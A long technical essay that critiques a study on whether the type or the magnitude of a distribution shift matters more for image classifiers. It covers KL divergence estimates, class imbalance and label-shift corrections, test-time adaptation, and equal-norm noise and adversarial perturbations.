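Clipping sets any pixel value that noise pushes above 1 to exactly 1, so noisy images contain many values exactly at the limits. A smooth density gives zero probability to any exact value, so the KL divergence from the flow's distribution is, strictly speaking, infinite. If Khorasani and colleagues also clipped the images without added noise, the divergence may be finite, but then the flow's formula no longer gives the exact density of those images either.

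The ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference later listed the work as *What Lies Beneath the Curve?* In the abstract, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues still claim that the type of shift matters more than its magnitude. They promised in the preprint to release code and models "soon", but as of October 2026 a public repository or a published reply is hard to find.

### Where the R² of 0.042 comes from

A straight line from KL_y to accuracy drop, fitted to the ten configuration averages in the table above, has an R² of 0.055. Replacing each average with three runs that have the reported standard deviation adds variation the line cannot explain and lowers the R² to 0.042. This matches the published value, so the regression almost certainly used KL_y.

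The slope of this line is negative, with the drop in accuracy shrinking by about 13 points for each extra nat of KL_y. That would be absurd if KL_y measured the size of the whole shift. The slope is negative because the most damaging configuration, balanced classes with noise of 0.15, has a KL_y of almost zero. That configuration contributes 89% of the variance in the ten drops. Without it, the slope becomes positive, at about 2 points per nat, and R² rises to 0.08.

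Fitting a curve wouldn't help much either. The four balanced configurations have the same KL_y but lost 0, 0.08, 1.97 and 20.75 points, and any function of KL_y has to predict the same loss for all four. The best such function explains only 17% of the variance in the averages. The low R² therefore results from leaving the noise out of the measure, and it isn't evidence about how well the full divergence predicts accuracy.

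The standard deviation of the added noise is a cruder measure of magnitude than KL divergence, but a linear fit on it still explains 55% of the variance in accuracy drop across the same ten configurations. The three balanced noise configurations differ only in magnitude, and tripling the noise increased the accuracy drop from under 0.1 points to more than 20. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that magnitude matters a great deal within one type of shift.

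### Did the noise destroy the features?

The validation scores are also evidence against the explanation that noise destroys the features a classifier needs. Even at the heaviest noise level, the networks did almost as well on noisy images as the baseline networks did on their own validation images, which they could not have done if the noise had hidden the animals. The networks failed when they went from noisy training images to cleaner test images.

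One possible cause is the normalization layers in a ResNet-50. During training, these layers store the mean and spread of the network's internal features, and at test time they use the stored values to rescale new features. Values learned from noisy images may fit cleaner images badly. This would explain why the same network does well on noisy images and poorly on cleaner ones, and perhaps why the results varied so much between seeds. Khorasani and colleagues did not test any mechanism, so this is only a guess.

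Noise might hide features from a network trained only on clean images and tested on noisy ones, but the 2026 experiment did not include that case.

Validation accuracy would have been a bad guide to these results. It was at least 98% in every configuration, and the highest value, 99.27%, came from the networks trained with both a 70/20/10 mix and noise of 0.10. Those networks had the second-worst test results of any group. Imbalance probably helped raise their validation score, because the validation images had the same skewed mix, and a network that leans towards the most common class does well on such a set.

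### Estimating the missing divergence

The paper gives no value for the within-class part of the KL, but it can be roughly estimated from how TarFlow works. The estimate below is not from Khorasani and colleagues, and it depends on an assumption about the noise already in their generated images.

Zhai and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the real photographs before training a TarFlow. When they used only the very faint noise customary for flows, sampling constantly ran into numerical problems and produced no sensible images. For AFHQ they chose a standard deviation of 0.07, and Khorasani and colleagues list the same value. A flow trained this way generates noisy images, so Zhai and colleagues clean them afterwards by moving every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the density.

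Khorasani and colleagues do not report whether they applied this cleaning step. If they didn't, each generated image is an underlying picture plus noise of 0.07 in every pixel value. This is more than the lightest noise in the experiment, and adding noise of 0.05 raises the total only to 0.086.

Let s be the standard deviation of the added noise and r = (s/0.07)². For a single pixel value whose underlying brightness is known, the divergence between the noisier and the original distribution is that between two Gaussians with the same centre:

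KL per value = ½ · [r − ln(1 + r)]

For noise of 0.05, r is 0.51 and the divergence is 0.049 nats per value. The noise is independent in each of the 196,608 values, so the total is about 9,600 nats. This is an upper limit because the calculation treats the underlying image as known, and not knowing it can only make the two distributions harder to tell apart.

The true value is lower to the extent that the pictures themselves vary. Overall brightness differs a lot from one picture to the next, so a little extra noise in it is hard to detect. The difference between two neighbouring pixels in a plain background is close to zero in every picture, so extra noise there is easy to detect. Noise of 0.05 adds about 96 nats if we cautiously assume that only one dimension in a hundred behaves like the plain background and the rest contribute nothing.

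| Shift in the training data | Estimated KL, all dimensions (nats) | Estimated KL, one dimension in 100 (nats) | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/20/10 class mix | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.28 |
| Noise of 0.05 | 9,600 | 96 | 0.08 |
| Noise of 0.10 | 91,000 | 910 | 1.97 |
| Noise of 0.15 | 282,000 | 2,800 | 20.75 |

(The value for the class mix is the measured KL_y. It needs no estimate, because changing the class mix leaves the images within each class alone.)

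The estimate ignores clipping and assumes that the flow faithfully reproduces its noisy training images. If Khorasani and colleagues cleaned their generated images, the images contain less noise to begin with, so the added noise stands out more and the divergence would be even larger. The unusually smooth texture of the images is weak evidence that the team cleaned them.

Another detail in the appendix is consistent with these large numbers. For AFHQ, Khorasani and colleagues computed the class probabilities with a "smoothing temperature" of 500, which normally means dividing every log-density by 500 before applying Bayes' rule. If an image's log-density is 1,000 nats higher under "cat" than under "dog", the exact odds are e^1000 to 1 in favour of "cat", but after the division they are only about 7 to 1. Such strong smoothing is useful only if the gaps between classes are typically hundreds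 or thousands of nats, far larger than a divergence of 0.293 nats.

The smoothing also means the class probabilities for AFHQ are not exact, although Khorasani and colleagues present them as exact. It doesn't change which of three equally common classes is the most likely, or affect KL_y or the accuracies in the experiment. It may have affected the estimate that the best possible classifier mislabels 0.23% of the images, depending on how they calculated it.

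### What a matched comparison would look like

Class imbalance cannot produce as large a divergence as the noise does. KL_y cannot exceed ln K, where K is the number of classes, so its maximum is 1.10 nats for three classes and 6.9 nats for a thousand. Reaching even the cautious estimate of 96 nats for the noise would take more than 10^41 classes.

To match the class imbalance's 0.293 nats, the noise would have to be much weaker. Under the same assumptions, its standard deviation would be about 0.0035 if every dimension counts and about 0.011 if one in a hundred does. Few people would notice this noise in a photograph, since it amounts to roughly 0.5 to 1.5 grey levels. Khorasani and colleagues did not test noise this weak. Since noise of 0.05 lowered accuracy by only 0.08 points, weaker noise would presumably cause no loss measurable with 2,000 test images. At equal KL, the 70/20/10 mix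 therefore probably does at least as much harm as noise, although both losses are close to zero.

The data do show that noise of 0.05 reduced accuracy no more than the 70/20/10 mix did, although its divergence was at least three hundred times as large, even on the cautious estimate. KL divergence is therefore a poor guide to lost accuracy when comparing a change in class proportions with a change in the images. This supports the general view that the type of shift matters, but not the claim that noise is more damaging than class imbalance at comparable KL.

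An extreme case contradicts that ranking. A network fine-tuned only on cats would learn to always answer "cat" and would be right on about a third of a balanced test set. It would lose about 64 points of accuracy at a divergence of 1.10 nats, while noise of 0.05 lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a point at an estimated divergence of 96 nats or more.

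## Is class imbalance harmless?

Class imbalance is nearly harmless when a classifier is about equally accurate on every class, or when the classes are easy to tell apart and each has plenty of training images. Otherwise it can lower accuracy by tens of points, even at the same label-marginal KL divergence where Khorasani and colleagues reported a loss of only 0.28 points.

### When only the test mix changes

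A fixed classifier keeps its accuracy on each class when only the test mix changes, as Lipton and colleagues proved for label shift. If a_k is its accuracy on class k, then

change in accuracy = Σ_k (q_k − p_k) · a_k

where p_k is the old share of class k and q_k is the new one. The shares that grow gain a total equal to TV, and the shares that shrink lose the same total. In the worst case, all of that probability moves from the classifier's best class to its worst. Accuracy can therefore change by at most TV times the gap between the best and worst class accuracies.

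The table applies this to the move from three equal classes to a 70/20/10 mix, with its TV of 0.367.

| Accuracy on each class (%) | Accuracy on the equal mix (%) | Easiest class at 70%, hardest at 10% | Hardest class at 70%, easiest at 10% | Largest possible change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99, 98, 96 | 97.7 | 98.5 (+0.8) | 96.7 (−1.0) | 1.1 |
| 95, 75, 40 | 70.0 | 85.5 (+15.5) | 52.5 (−17.5) | 20.2 |

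The type and size of the shift are the same in all four cases, but accuracy changes about eighteen times as much for the second classifier as for the first. It rises or falls depending on which class becomes common.

With many classes, the gains and losses in accuracy tend to cancel. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) tested a fixed vision transformer on clean photographs from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its accuracy was 85.3% with equal classes, 86.2% when the most common class was 10 times as frequent as the rarest, and 84.9% when it was 100 times as frequent. This last mix has a KL_y of 0.58 nats and a TV of 0.46, so the ceiling is far above the observed drop of 0.4 points. If the common classes are no easier or harder than the rest, and class accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical change is about half a point. Each test stream had 5,000 images, so sampling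 error is also about half a point.

Even when accuracy holds steady, the classifier may be doing worse than it could. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, trained small neural networks on equal numbers from two artificial classes, then varied the first class's share of the test data from 10% to 90%. Average accuracy stayed between 87.0% and 90.4%. At a share of 10% it was 90.1%, but the same networks reached 94.0% once their outputs took the new mix into account. (By the formula above, the nine uncorrected accuracies should lie on a straight line. The one for equal classes is 2.3 points too low, which is more than sampling error readily explains, so small differences in this experiment mean little.)

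### Training on a long tail

Skewed training data can do much more damage. Researchers usually study this with long-tailed datasets, in which a few classes have many images and most have few. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT are cut-down versions of two collections of small photographs, with 10 and 100 classes. Each class is smaller than the one before by a constant factor. *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026) describes CIFAR-100-LT at ratio 100 as having 500 images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. The test sets stay balanced, following the protocol in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (2019).

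*Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) reports results for a 32-layer residual network trained from scratch with the standard loss. The table lists the drops in accuracy relative to training on the full balanced data, along with the KL_y and image counts calculated from the rule for class sizes.

| Imbalance ratio | CIFAR-10-LT: KL_y (nats) | Images | Accuracy drop (points) | CIFAR-100-LT: KL_y (nats) | Images | Accuracy drop (points) |
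|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 20,400 | 7.0 | 0.20 | 19,600 | 15.2 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 17,000 | 11.2 | 0.31 | 15,900 | 19.8 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 14,000 | 18.6 | 0.47 | 12,600 | 27.1 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 12,400 | 23.0 | 0.59 | 10,800 | 32.6 |
| 200 | 0.78 | 11,200 | 27.7 | 0.71 | 9,500 | 36.1 |

The balanced networks scored 93.4% on CIFAR-10 and 70.9% on CIFAR-100. Within each dataset, accuracy falls steadily as KL_y rises, so magnitude matters. However, KL_y is a poor predictor of accuracy loss across datasets. At ratio 10, CIFAR-100-LT has a slightly lower KL_y than CIFAR-10-LT but loses twice as many percentage points of accuracy.

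ImageNet-LT shows a similar gap at a larger scale. It has 115,846 images in 1,000 classes, and *VICAL* (2026) gives class sizes from 1,280 down to 5, following a Pareto curve. If the sizes follow that curve closely, KL_y is only about half a nat, slightly lower than for CIFAR-100-LT at ratio 100. ImageNet-LT has a higher imbalance ratio, 256, but that ratio depends only on the two extreme classes. In *Prior2Posterior* (2024), six specialised methods reach between 49.6% and 57.8% on ImageNet-LT, and one of them scores 52.7% with a ResNet-50. In *Class-Balanced Loss*, a ResNet-50 scores 76.1% after training on the full ImageNet data, which contain eleven times as many images.

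### Skew or too few images?

All of these benchmarks create imbalance by throwing images away. The drops therefore combine the effect of skew with that of having fewer images.

The brightness example isolates the effect of skew. Cats again centre on −1 and dogs on +1, but the training data now contain seven dogs for every cat, a KL_y of 0.32 nats. With unlimited data, the learner finds the best cut-off for this mix exactly. If each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best cut-off moves from 0 to −0.24, because an ambiguous reading is now more likely to be a dog. Accuracy on a balanced test set drops from 97.7% to 96.4%. If the standard deviation is 1, the classes overlap more and the cut-off moves to −0.97. Accuracy then drops from 84.1% to 74.3%, and the classifier recognises barely half the cats. If the standard deviation is 0.25, accuracy drops by less than 0.01 percentage points.

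Skew alone can therefore lower accuracy by ten points or not at all at the same KL_y, depending on how much the classes overlap. A trained model behaves the same way in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025), where logistic regression became less accurate on the rarer of two Gaussian classes as the imbalance ratio rose from 1 to 5.

Scarcity of images has a separate effect. *The Devil is in the Tails* (2017) started with equal classes and added training images to only some of them. The enlarged classes became more accurate, while the others benefited little, if at all. Adding images this way raises KL_y, so the same KL_y can come from adding useful data or from discarding it. *SELECT* (2024), a benchmark of ways to assemble training sets, attributes the accuracy losses of one web-scale collection mainly to classes with very few images. Dataset size and overall skew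 were only weakly related to the losses. Rebalancing the classes that had 101 to 500 images raised accuracy by about 6 points with 100 classes and by more than 25 points with 1,000 classes.

*Distilling Long-tailed Datasets* (2024) made a cleaner comparison by using a long-tailed set and a balanced set of 11,203 images each, and found gaps of up to 28.6 points. The experiment was on dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images, so the figure may not apply to ordinary training.

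Better methods also recover some of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT without adding images. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) collects results at ratio 100, where standard training scores 38.5% and later methods reach 48.7%, 50.8% and 53.4%. At least some of the 32.6 points in the table above therefore come from how the network uses its images. It is hard to say how many, because a better training recipe might also help on balanced data, and the 53.4% came from a different network, a ResNet-34.

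Pretraining can also mask the harm from imbalance, since a network that already has useful features needs fewer images of a rare class. *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (2021) compared balanced and imbalanced pretraining on equal numbers of images. In every configuration, networks pretrained without labels lost less from imbalance than networks pretrained with labels. Imbalance barely reduced accuracy on the synthetic animals, but there the classes hardly overlapped, ImageNet pretraining supplied the features, and even the rarest class had about 400 training images.

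### Failures that the average hides

The 38.5% for standard training on CIFAR-100-LT is an average over classes with very different accuracies. The network scores 64.6% on classes with more than 100 training images, 11.9% on classes with fewer than about 20, and 36.9% on those in between.

If the test set had the same skew as the training set, the first group would supply 81% of the test images and the last group 3%. Overall accuracy would be roughly 59%, even though the network would still misclassify seven in eight images from the rarest classes. Raising accuracy on the last group from 11.9% to 50% would add only about one point to the overall figure.

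*A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (Buda, Maki and Mazurowski, 2017) uses the area under the ROC curve as its main measure because of such problems with accuracy. This measures how well a classifier ranks examples of a class above the others, so it doesn't depend on a single cut-off. When only accuracy is available, a balanced test set is the simpler remedy.

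### Correcting the outputs for a new mix

Label shift has an unusually simple correction because p(x|y) stays the same. To adapt a classifier's probabilities to a new mix, one only has to replace the old class shares with the new ones:

corrected probability of class y ∝ [q(y) / p(y)] · p(y|x)

The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Saerens and colleagues already described this formula as well known.

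For example, suppose a network trained on 70% cats, 20% dogs and 10% wild animals assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to an image. On a balanced test set, the corrected probabilities are 17%, 36% and 47%, so the prediction changes from "cat" to "wild". If the original probabilities are 99%, 0.7% and 0.3%, the corrected probability of "cat" is still 96%. Both the correction and the harm from imbalance are largest for ambiguous images.

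Logit adjustment applies the same idea to a network's logits, the raw scores that it turns into probabilities. For a balanced test set, one subtracts ln p(y) from the score of each class. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) gives a version with an adjustable strength, τ:

predicted class = the y with the largest value of f_y(x) − τ · ln p(y)

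Here f_y(x) is the score of class y. That competition had 6,472 images of the most common snake and 5 of the rarest, and its scoring weighted all species equally. In the brightness example, the adjustment with τ = 1 moves the cut-off back to 0 and recovers all the lost accuracy. Added noise has no comparable remedy, because it changes the images within each class, which one fixed factor per class cannot undo.

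The class mix in the test data is often unknown, but it can be estimated without labels. Saerens and colleagues start with the class shares in the training data, correct the classifier's output probabilities using the current estimate, and average the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate. They repeat this until the estimate settles, which took at most five rounds on their artificial data. They also tried the method on three medical datasets, with networks trained on equal numbers from each class and tested on a 20/80 mix.

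| Dataset | Uncorrected accuracy (%) | Corrected with estimated shares (%) | Corrected with true shares (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 67.4 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| Breast cancer | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Liver disorders | 68.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |

The correction helps least on the breast cancer data, where the network was already accurate.

Lipton and colleagues estimate each class's share of the new data from the classifier's known error rates. Suppose a test flags 80% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. If it flags 35% of a new group, then (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 40% of the group are sick. With more classes, this becomes a system of linear equations. The method needs only the classifier's predictions, which may be biased or badly calibrated. It fails if the test data contain a class that was absent in training, or if the classifier cannot tell some classes apart. A rare class that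 the classifier never predicts is also a problem, although using predicted probabilities instead of final labels may help.

Correcting for a shift that has not happened can lower accuracy. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 after removing 90% of the images from five classes. Dividing the network's outputs by each class's share of the training data worked best when the test data became roughly balanced, but lowered accuracy when the test data kept the original skew. Saerens and colleagues suggest testing statistically whether the class mix has changed before correcting for it. A mix that keeps changing is harder to handle because most estimators need a whole batch of test data at once, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes.

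Reweighting is also limited when classes are very rare. The true p(x|y) may be unchanged, but a network trained on only five images of a class learns little about it, and reweighting adds no information. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) makes this objection to logit adjustment. The bias in a trained network may also differ from the class shares in its training data. *Prior2Posterior* therefore estimates the bias from the network's average predictions, which raised accuracy on ImageNet-LT by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

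Correcting for class imbalance can also go too far. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) combined its image augmentation with logit adjustment and reached 47.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100. Adding class-balanced sampling raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4%, but lowered it on the most common classes from 62.4% to 48.7%, and overall accuracy fell to 45.0%.

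### Networks that adapt to a skewed stream

The formula for a changed test mix assumes a fixed classifier. Test-time adaptation breaks this assumption by updating a network on unlabelled test images as they arrive, usually to cope with noise, blur or other corruption. A skewed stream of images can then change the classifier itself.

Class imbalance can hurt methods whose normalization layers rescale features with the mean and spread of the current batch of test images. If the batch contains mostly dogs, the mean largely reflects the features of dogs, and subtracting it removes information that the network needs to recognise them. *NOTE* (2022) tested streams in which images of the same class tend to arrive together, and some methods did worse with adaptation than without it. Its own method keeps a memory of earlier images so that each update uses a more even mix of classes.

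The other weakness is that the network learns from its own predictions. If it slightly overpredicts a class, the next update strengthens that tendency, and the network may eventually predict only a few classes. Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) studied this in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, using heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs. In each segment of their stream, 50 classes had 100 images each and the other 950 had one each, which gives a KL_y of about 2.1 nats. The 50 favoured classes changed with each type of corruption.

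| Speed of adaptation | Error without balancing (%) | Error with balancing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 86.8 ± 14.4 | 48.1 ± 1.1 |
| Medium | 48.3 ± 4.4 | 42.9 ± 0.7 |
| Slow | 47.5 ± 0.6 | 49.1 ± 0.4 |

With fast adaptation, the network collapsed in two of three runs. Its average error on clean photographs afterwards was 76.4%, so it had also lost much of its original ability. Balancing, which rescales recent predictions towards equal class totals before the network learns from them, prevented the collapses, even though the classes in these streams were not equally common. With slow adaptation, balancing was slightly harmful.

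Other recent methods also handle class imbalance fairly well. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) introduced SAR, which limits unreliable updates. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), which presents SAR's successor, reports that SAR averages 59.9% accuracy on moderately corrupted ImageNet photographs when some classes are absent at any given moment. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) presents a method that adapts a model without access to its internals. It reaches 61.8% on skewed streams, only slightly below its result on evenly mixed ones.

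The skew alone does not seem to cause these collapses. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* ran seven adaptation methods on its clean ImageNet streams, and none changed accuracy by more than half a point, even at an imbalance ratio of 100. Those streams were short and less skewed than Amar and Lindenbaum's, so the comparison is not exact. But the result fits the view of Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BP-TTA*, that class imbalance and changes in the images interact. Adding up the accuracy losses measured separately for each type of shift could badly underestimate their combined harm to a network that adapts.

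## What happens when different image perturbations are held to the same size?

Noise, blur and stripes change an image's pixels. The size of that change can be measured by its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences between the original and altered images. Researchers can fix this norm and vary only the pattern they add, so that every image moves equally far from its original but in different directions. Some patterns then barely affect accuracy, while others severely reduce it. These experiments compare only kinds of input corruption. They don't cover label shift, such as class imbalance, because it leaves the images unchanged and so has no pixel norm.

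### Adding one frequency at a time

Any image is a sum of waves, which look like stripes of different widths and directions. Broad stripes (low frequencies) carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field. Narrow stripes (high frequencies) carry edges and fine texture. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested how much each striped pattern hurts a classifier. They scaled the pattern at frequency coordinates (i, j) to a norm of 1, called it U_ij, and computed

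altered image = X + r · v · U_ij

Here X is the original image, v is the chosen norm and r is +1 or −1 at random. For each frequency, they altered each colour channel separately and measured the error rate on the altered test images. Plotting the error rates gives a Fourier heat map, a square with the lowest frequencies at its centre. The norm is the same at every point of the map, so any variation in error comes from the pattern.

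An experiment on CIFAR-10 compared three networks of the same design. The first had ordinary training, the second was trained on images with random Gaussian noise added (noise augmentation), and the third was trained on images with perturbations chosen to cause errors (adversarial training). Their error rates on unaltered images were 3.7%, 6.3% and 12.7%. With patterns of norm 4, the ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were far less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest.

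The ordinary and noise-augmented ImageNet networks differed in the same way at norm 15.7. Yin and colleagues' third ImageNet network used AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, instead of adversarial training. It had the largest robust area around the centre of the map. The map covers only the central 63 by 63 frequencies out of 224 by 224, so even its edges represent fairly coarse patterns.

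The heat maps show error as colour, and the paper gives numbers for only a few points. The table adds the typical change per pixel value, calculated from the norm.

| Test images | Norm per colour channel | Typical change (grey levels out of 255) | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 32 | Ordinary network fails at all but the lowest frequencies |
| ImageNet | 15.7 | 18 | Error above 70% at some frequencies, against 24% on unaltered images |
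| ImageNet | 24 | 27 | Error above 90% at some frequencies |
| ImageNet | 40 | 46 | Error of at least 95% over a large area around the centre |

Size also matters. A larger norm raises the error at the worst frequencies, and by norm 40 few frequencies near the centre of the map still have low error.

### Training changes which frequencies do harm

Yin and colleagues also added random noise across whole frequency bands to CIFAR-10 images, always scaled to a norm of 8. With noise in the narrowest low-frequency band, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either of the others. With high-frequency noise, the other two did much better than the ordinary network. The norm and frequency of the noise are therefore not enough to predict which network will make more errors without knowing how each was trained.

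The likely reason is that networks rely on different parts of the image. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on photographs with the low frequencies removed, and the networks reached over 50% accuracy using details that people can hardly see. A network that depends on such details fails when noise covers them. Training with added noise makes these details unreliable, so the network relies more on coarser features, and coarse disturbances hurt it more.

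Even matching the size of two perturbations at every frequency does not make them equivalent. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise", random noise with the same typical strength as artificial fog at each frequency. Training a network on this noise made it more robust to low-frequency patterns but lowered its accuracy on the heaviest fog from 74% to 46%. Matching strength at each frequency does not match how the waves that make up each perturbation line up with each other and with the picture.

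A single ranking of frequencies therefore seems unlikely to hold for all classifiers. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measured sensitivity from the gradient of the network's loss and found that the sensitive frequencies depend on the dataset, training method and architecture. The pruning method also matters. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) used heat maps to compare CIFAR-10 networks with 90% of their weights removed, and those pruned with its own method lost less accuracy at low frequencies than those pruned with the other methods tested.

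### Random and worst-case perturbations

The stripes above are the same for every image, but an adversary can choose, for each image, the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. Comparing this perturbation with a random one of the same norm shows the most that direction can matter.

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) calculated how much larger random noise must be than a worst-case perturbation to reach a class boundary. If the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance D, the worst-case perturbation points straight at it and needs a norm of only D. In d dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves only about 1/√d in any given direction, so random noise needs a norm of roughly √d · D to reach the same boundary.

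A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values, and √d is about 388. Let D be 0.2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

- The worst-case perturbation has norm 0.2, which changes a typical pixel value by 0.13 of a grey level. Nobody could see it.
- Random noise needs a norm of about 78, or 51 grey levels per value. Nobody could miss it.
- Random noise with a norm of only 0.2 moves the image about 0.0005 towards or away from the boundary, so it almost never changes the answer.

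For the smaller CIFAR-10 images, √d is 55, so the gap grows with resolution.

Real class boundaries are curved, but Fawzi and colleagues proved that the rule still holds if the curvature is small enough. They also analyzed the case where an adversary can use only m randomly chosen dimensions, for which the factor is √(d/m). Control over 1% of the dimensions reduces it from 388 to 10. On four image networks, with m ranging from 1% to 100% of the dimensions, the measured norms were on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones. Those tests did not include a single random direction, for which the rule gives only a rough scale because some directions run almost parallel to the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) extended the analysis to Gaussian and other random noise and reported accurate predictions for deep networks.

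Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned the same geometry into a way of predicting one kind of failure from the other. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ makes the classifier err on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, a flat boundary must lie at

distance to the nearest error = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. On CIFAR-10 the noisy copies themselves lie about 5.5 from the original, some 24 times as far. For a 224 by 224 colour image they would lie 39 away, or 167 times as far.

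Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the distance to the nearest error that a search could find, and the two were close for most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. The largest gap was for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose nearest errors were farther away than predicted from its failures in noise. For images that are already noisy, a theorem removes the need to assume a flat boundary. It shows that, for any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, as long as μ is below one half.

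Random noise and adversarial attacks thus expose the same region of misclassified inputs. The error rate under noise depends on how much of the space around an image that region fills, while an attack searches for the region's nearest edge. At equal norm, adversarial perturbations cause far more errors than random noise, but this gap is a poor guide to how much ordinary corruptions differ, because the direction of an adversarial perturbation is chosen to cause errors.

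### What an equal norm keeps equal

If two perturbations each change every image by the same norm v, both shifted distributions are within a Wasserstein distance of v from the original. This is because moving each image to its altered version turns the original distribution into the shifted one, and every image moves exactly v. The Wasserstein distance may be much less than v, since there can be a shorter way to turn one distribution into the other. For example, a brightened image can be identical to a different image in the original distribution.

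KL divergence has no such common upper bound. If the amount of a striped pattern in ordinary images follows a Gaussian distribution, and we add Gaussian noise of a fixed strength along that pattern only, the KL is larger when the amount of the pattern varies less across ordinary images, as in the estimate for the synthetic animals.

| Natural variation along the pattern | Wasserstein distance, as a share of its ceiling | KL (nats) |
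|---|---|---|
| 10 times the noise | 5% | 0.00002 |
| Equal to the noise | 41% | 0.15 |
| One tenth of the noise | 90% | 48 |

The noise has the same average norm in every row, yet the KL varies by a factor of about two million. Yin and colleagues show that natural images vary mostly at low frequencies, so high-frequency noise will usually produce a much larger KL than low-frequency noise of equal norm.

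This means that the magnitude of the shift, measured by KL, can roughly explain the first heat map, but it explains the noise-augmented network's results less easily. The ordinary network failed everywhere except at the lowest frequencies, roughly as expected if KL determined the damage and the kind of pattern did not matter. The noise-augmented network's training images varied more along every pattern, so the test perturbations should have been slightly smaller shifts from its training data at all frequencies. Yet at the lowest frequencies, its error rate was more than double the ordinary network's.

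### Pixel norms and human eyes

A more common complaint about pixel norms is that they don't measure how different two images look to people. Shifting a finely textured photograph sideways by one pixel can change most of its pixel values without visibly changing the picture, while a small smudge can make a 3 look like an 8. If perturbations with equal norms look unequal to people, the differences in accuracy may only reflect how badly each perturbation degrades the image.

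In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) showed 14 people and 76 networks low-contrast grey photographs from 16 categories, with noise added in one of seven frequency bands. Noise of a given strength had the same power in every band. For each band, they found the strength that reduced accuracy to 50%.

People were sensitive only to noise in a range of frequencies about one octave wide, meaning that the highest frequency is twice the lowest. The complaint is therefore right that perturbations with the same norm are not equally visible to people, or at least not equally disruptive. The networks' range was two to four times as wide, so they failed on noise that people could ignore. Adversarial training, which made networks more robust to worst-case perturbations, widened the range further.

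One could answer the complaint directly by adjusting each perturbation until it impairs people equally, then comparing how much accuracy the networks lose. Published experiments of that kind are hard to find, but the results of Subramanian and colleagues suggest a likely outcome. Outside the narrow range of frequencies people rely on, only very strong noise makes them fail, and networks would fail at much weaker noise. Matching perturbations by human performance would therefore probably leave large differences between frequency bands and might even widen some of them.

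Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar mismatch with coloured geometric masks laid over photographs. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every opacity, but several of the five networks tested alongside them often lost much of their accuracy under the faintest mask. A network fine-tuned on such masks generalised to new shapes but not to new colours. Their wider survey tested 36 vision models on six kinds of perturbation without limiting the perturbations' size, so its results cannot be used to rank the kinds at equal norm.

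### Do the differences persist in current models?

Mostly they do, although there are few good equal-norm tests of recent models. The closest to Yin and colleagues' design is *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), which studied language models that also accept images. The researchers first measured each model's sensitivity at each frequency by showing it patterns of increasing contrast and asking whether a pattern was there. They then altered photographs from ten ImageNet classes one frequency band at a time, with the same root-mean-square pixel change for every band (for images of one size, the same as equal norm).

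In InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, the two models reported, accuracy fell most when the altered frequency band was one where the model had detected patterns best. Adding noise to a band also reduced accuracy more than removing image content from it, even though the pixel change was equal. Two models from one family are weak evidence, and these were chosen because their sensitivity peaks at intermediate frequencies. But with the pixel norm controlled, both the frequency and the kind of alteration still affected accuracy.

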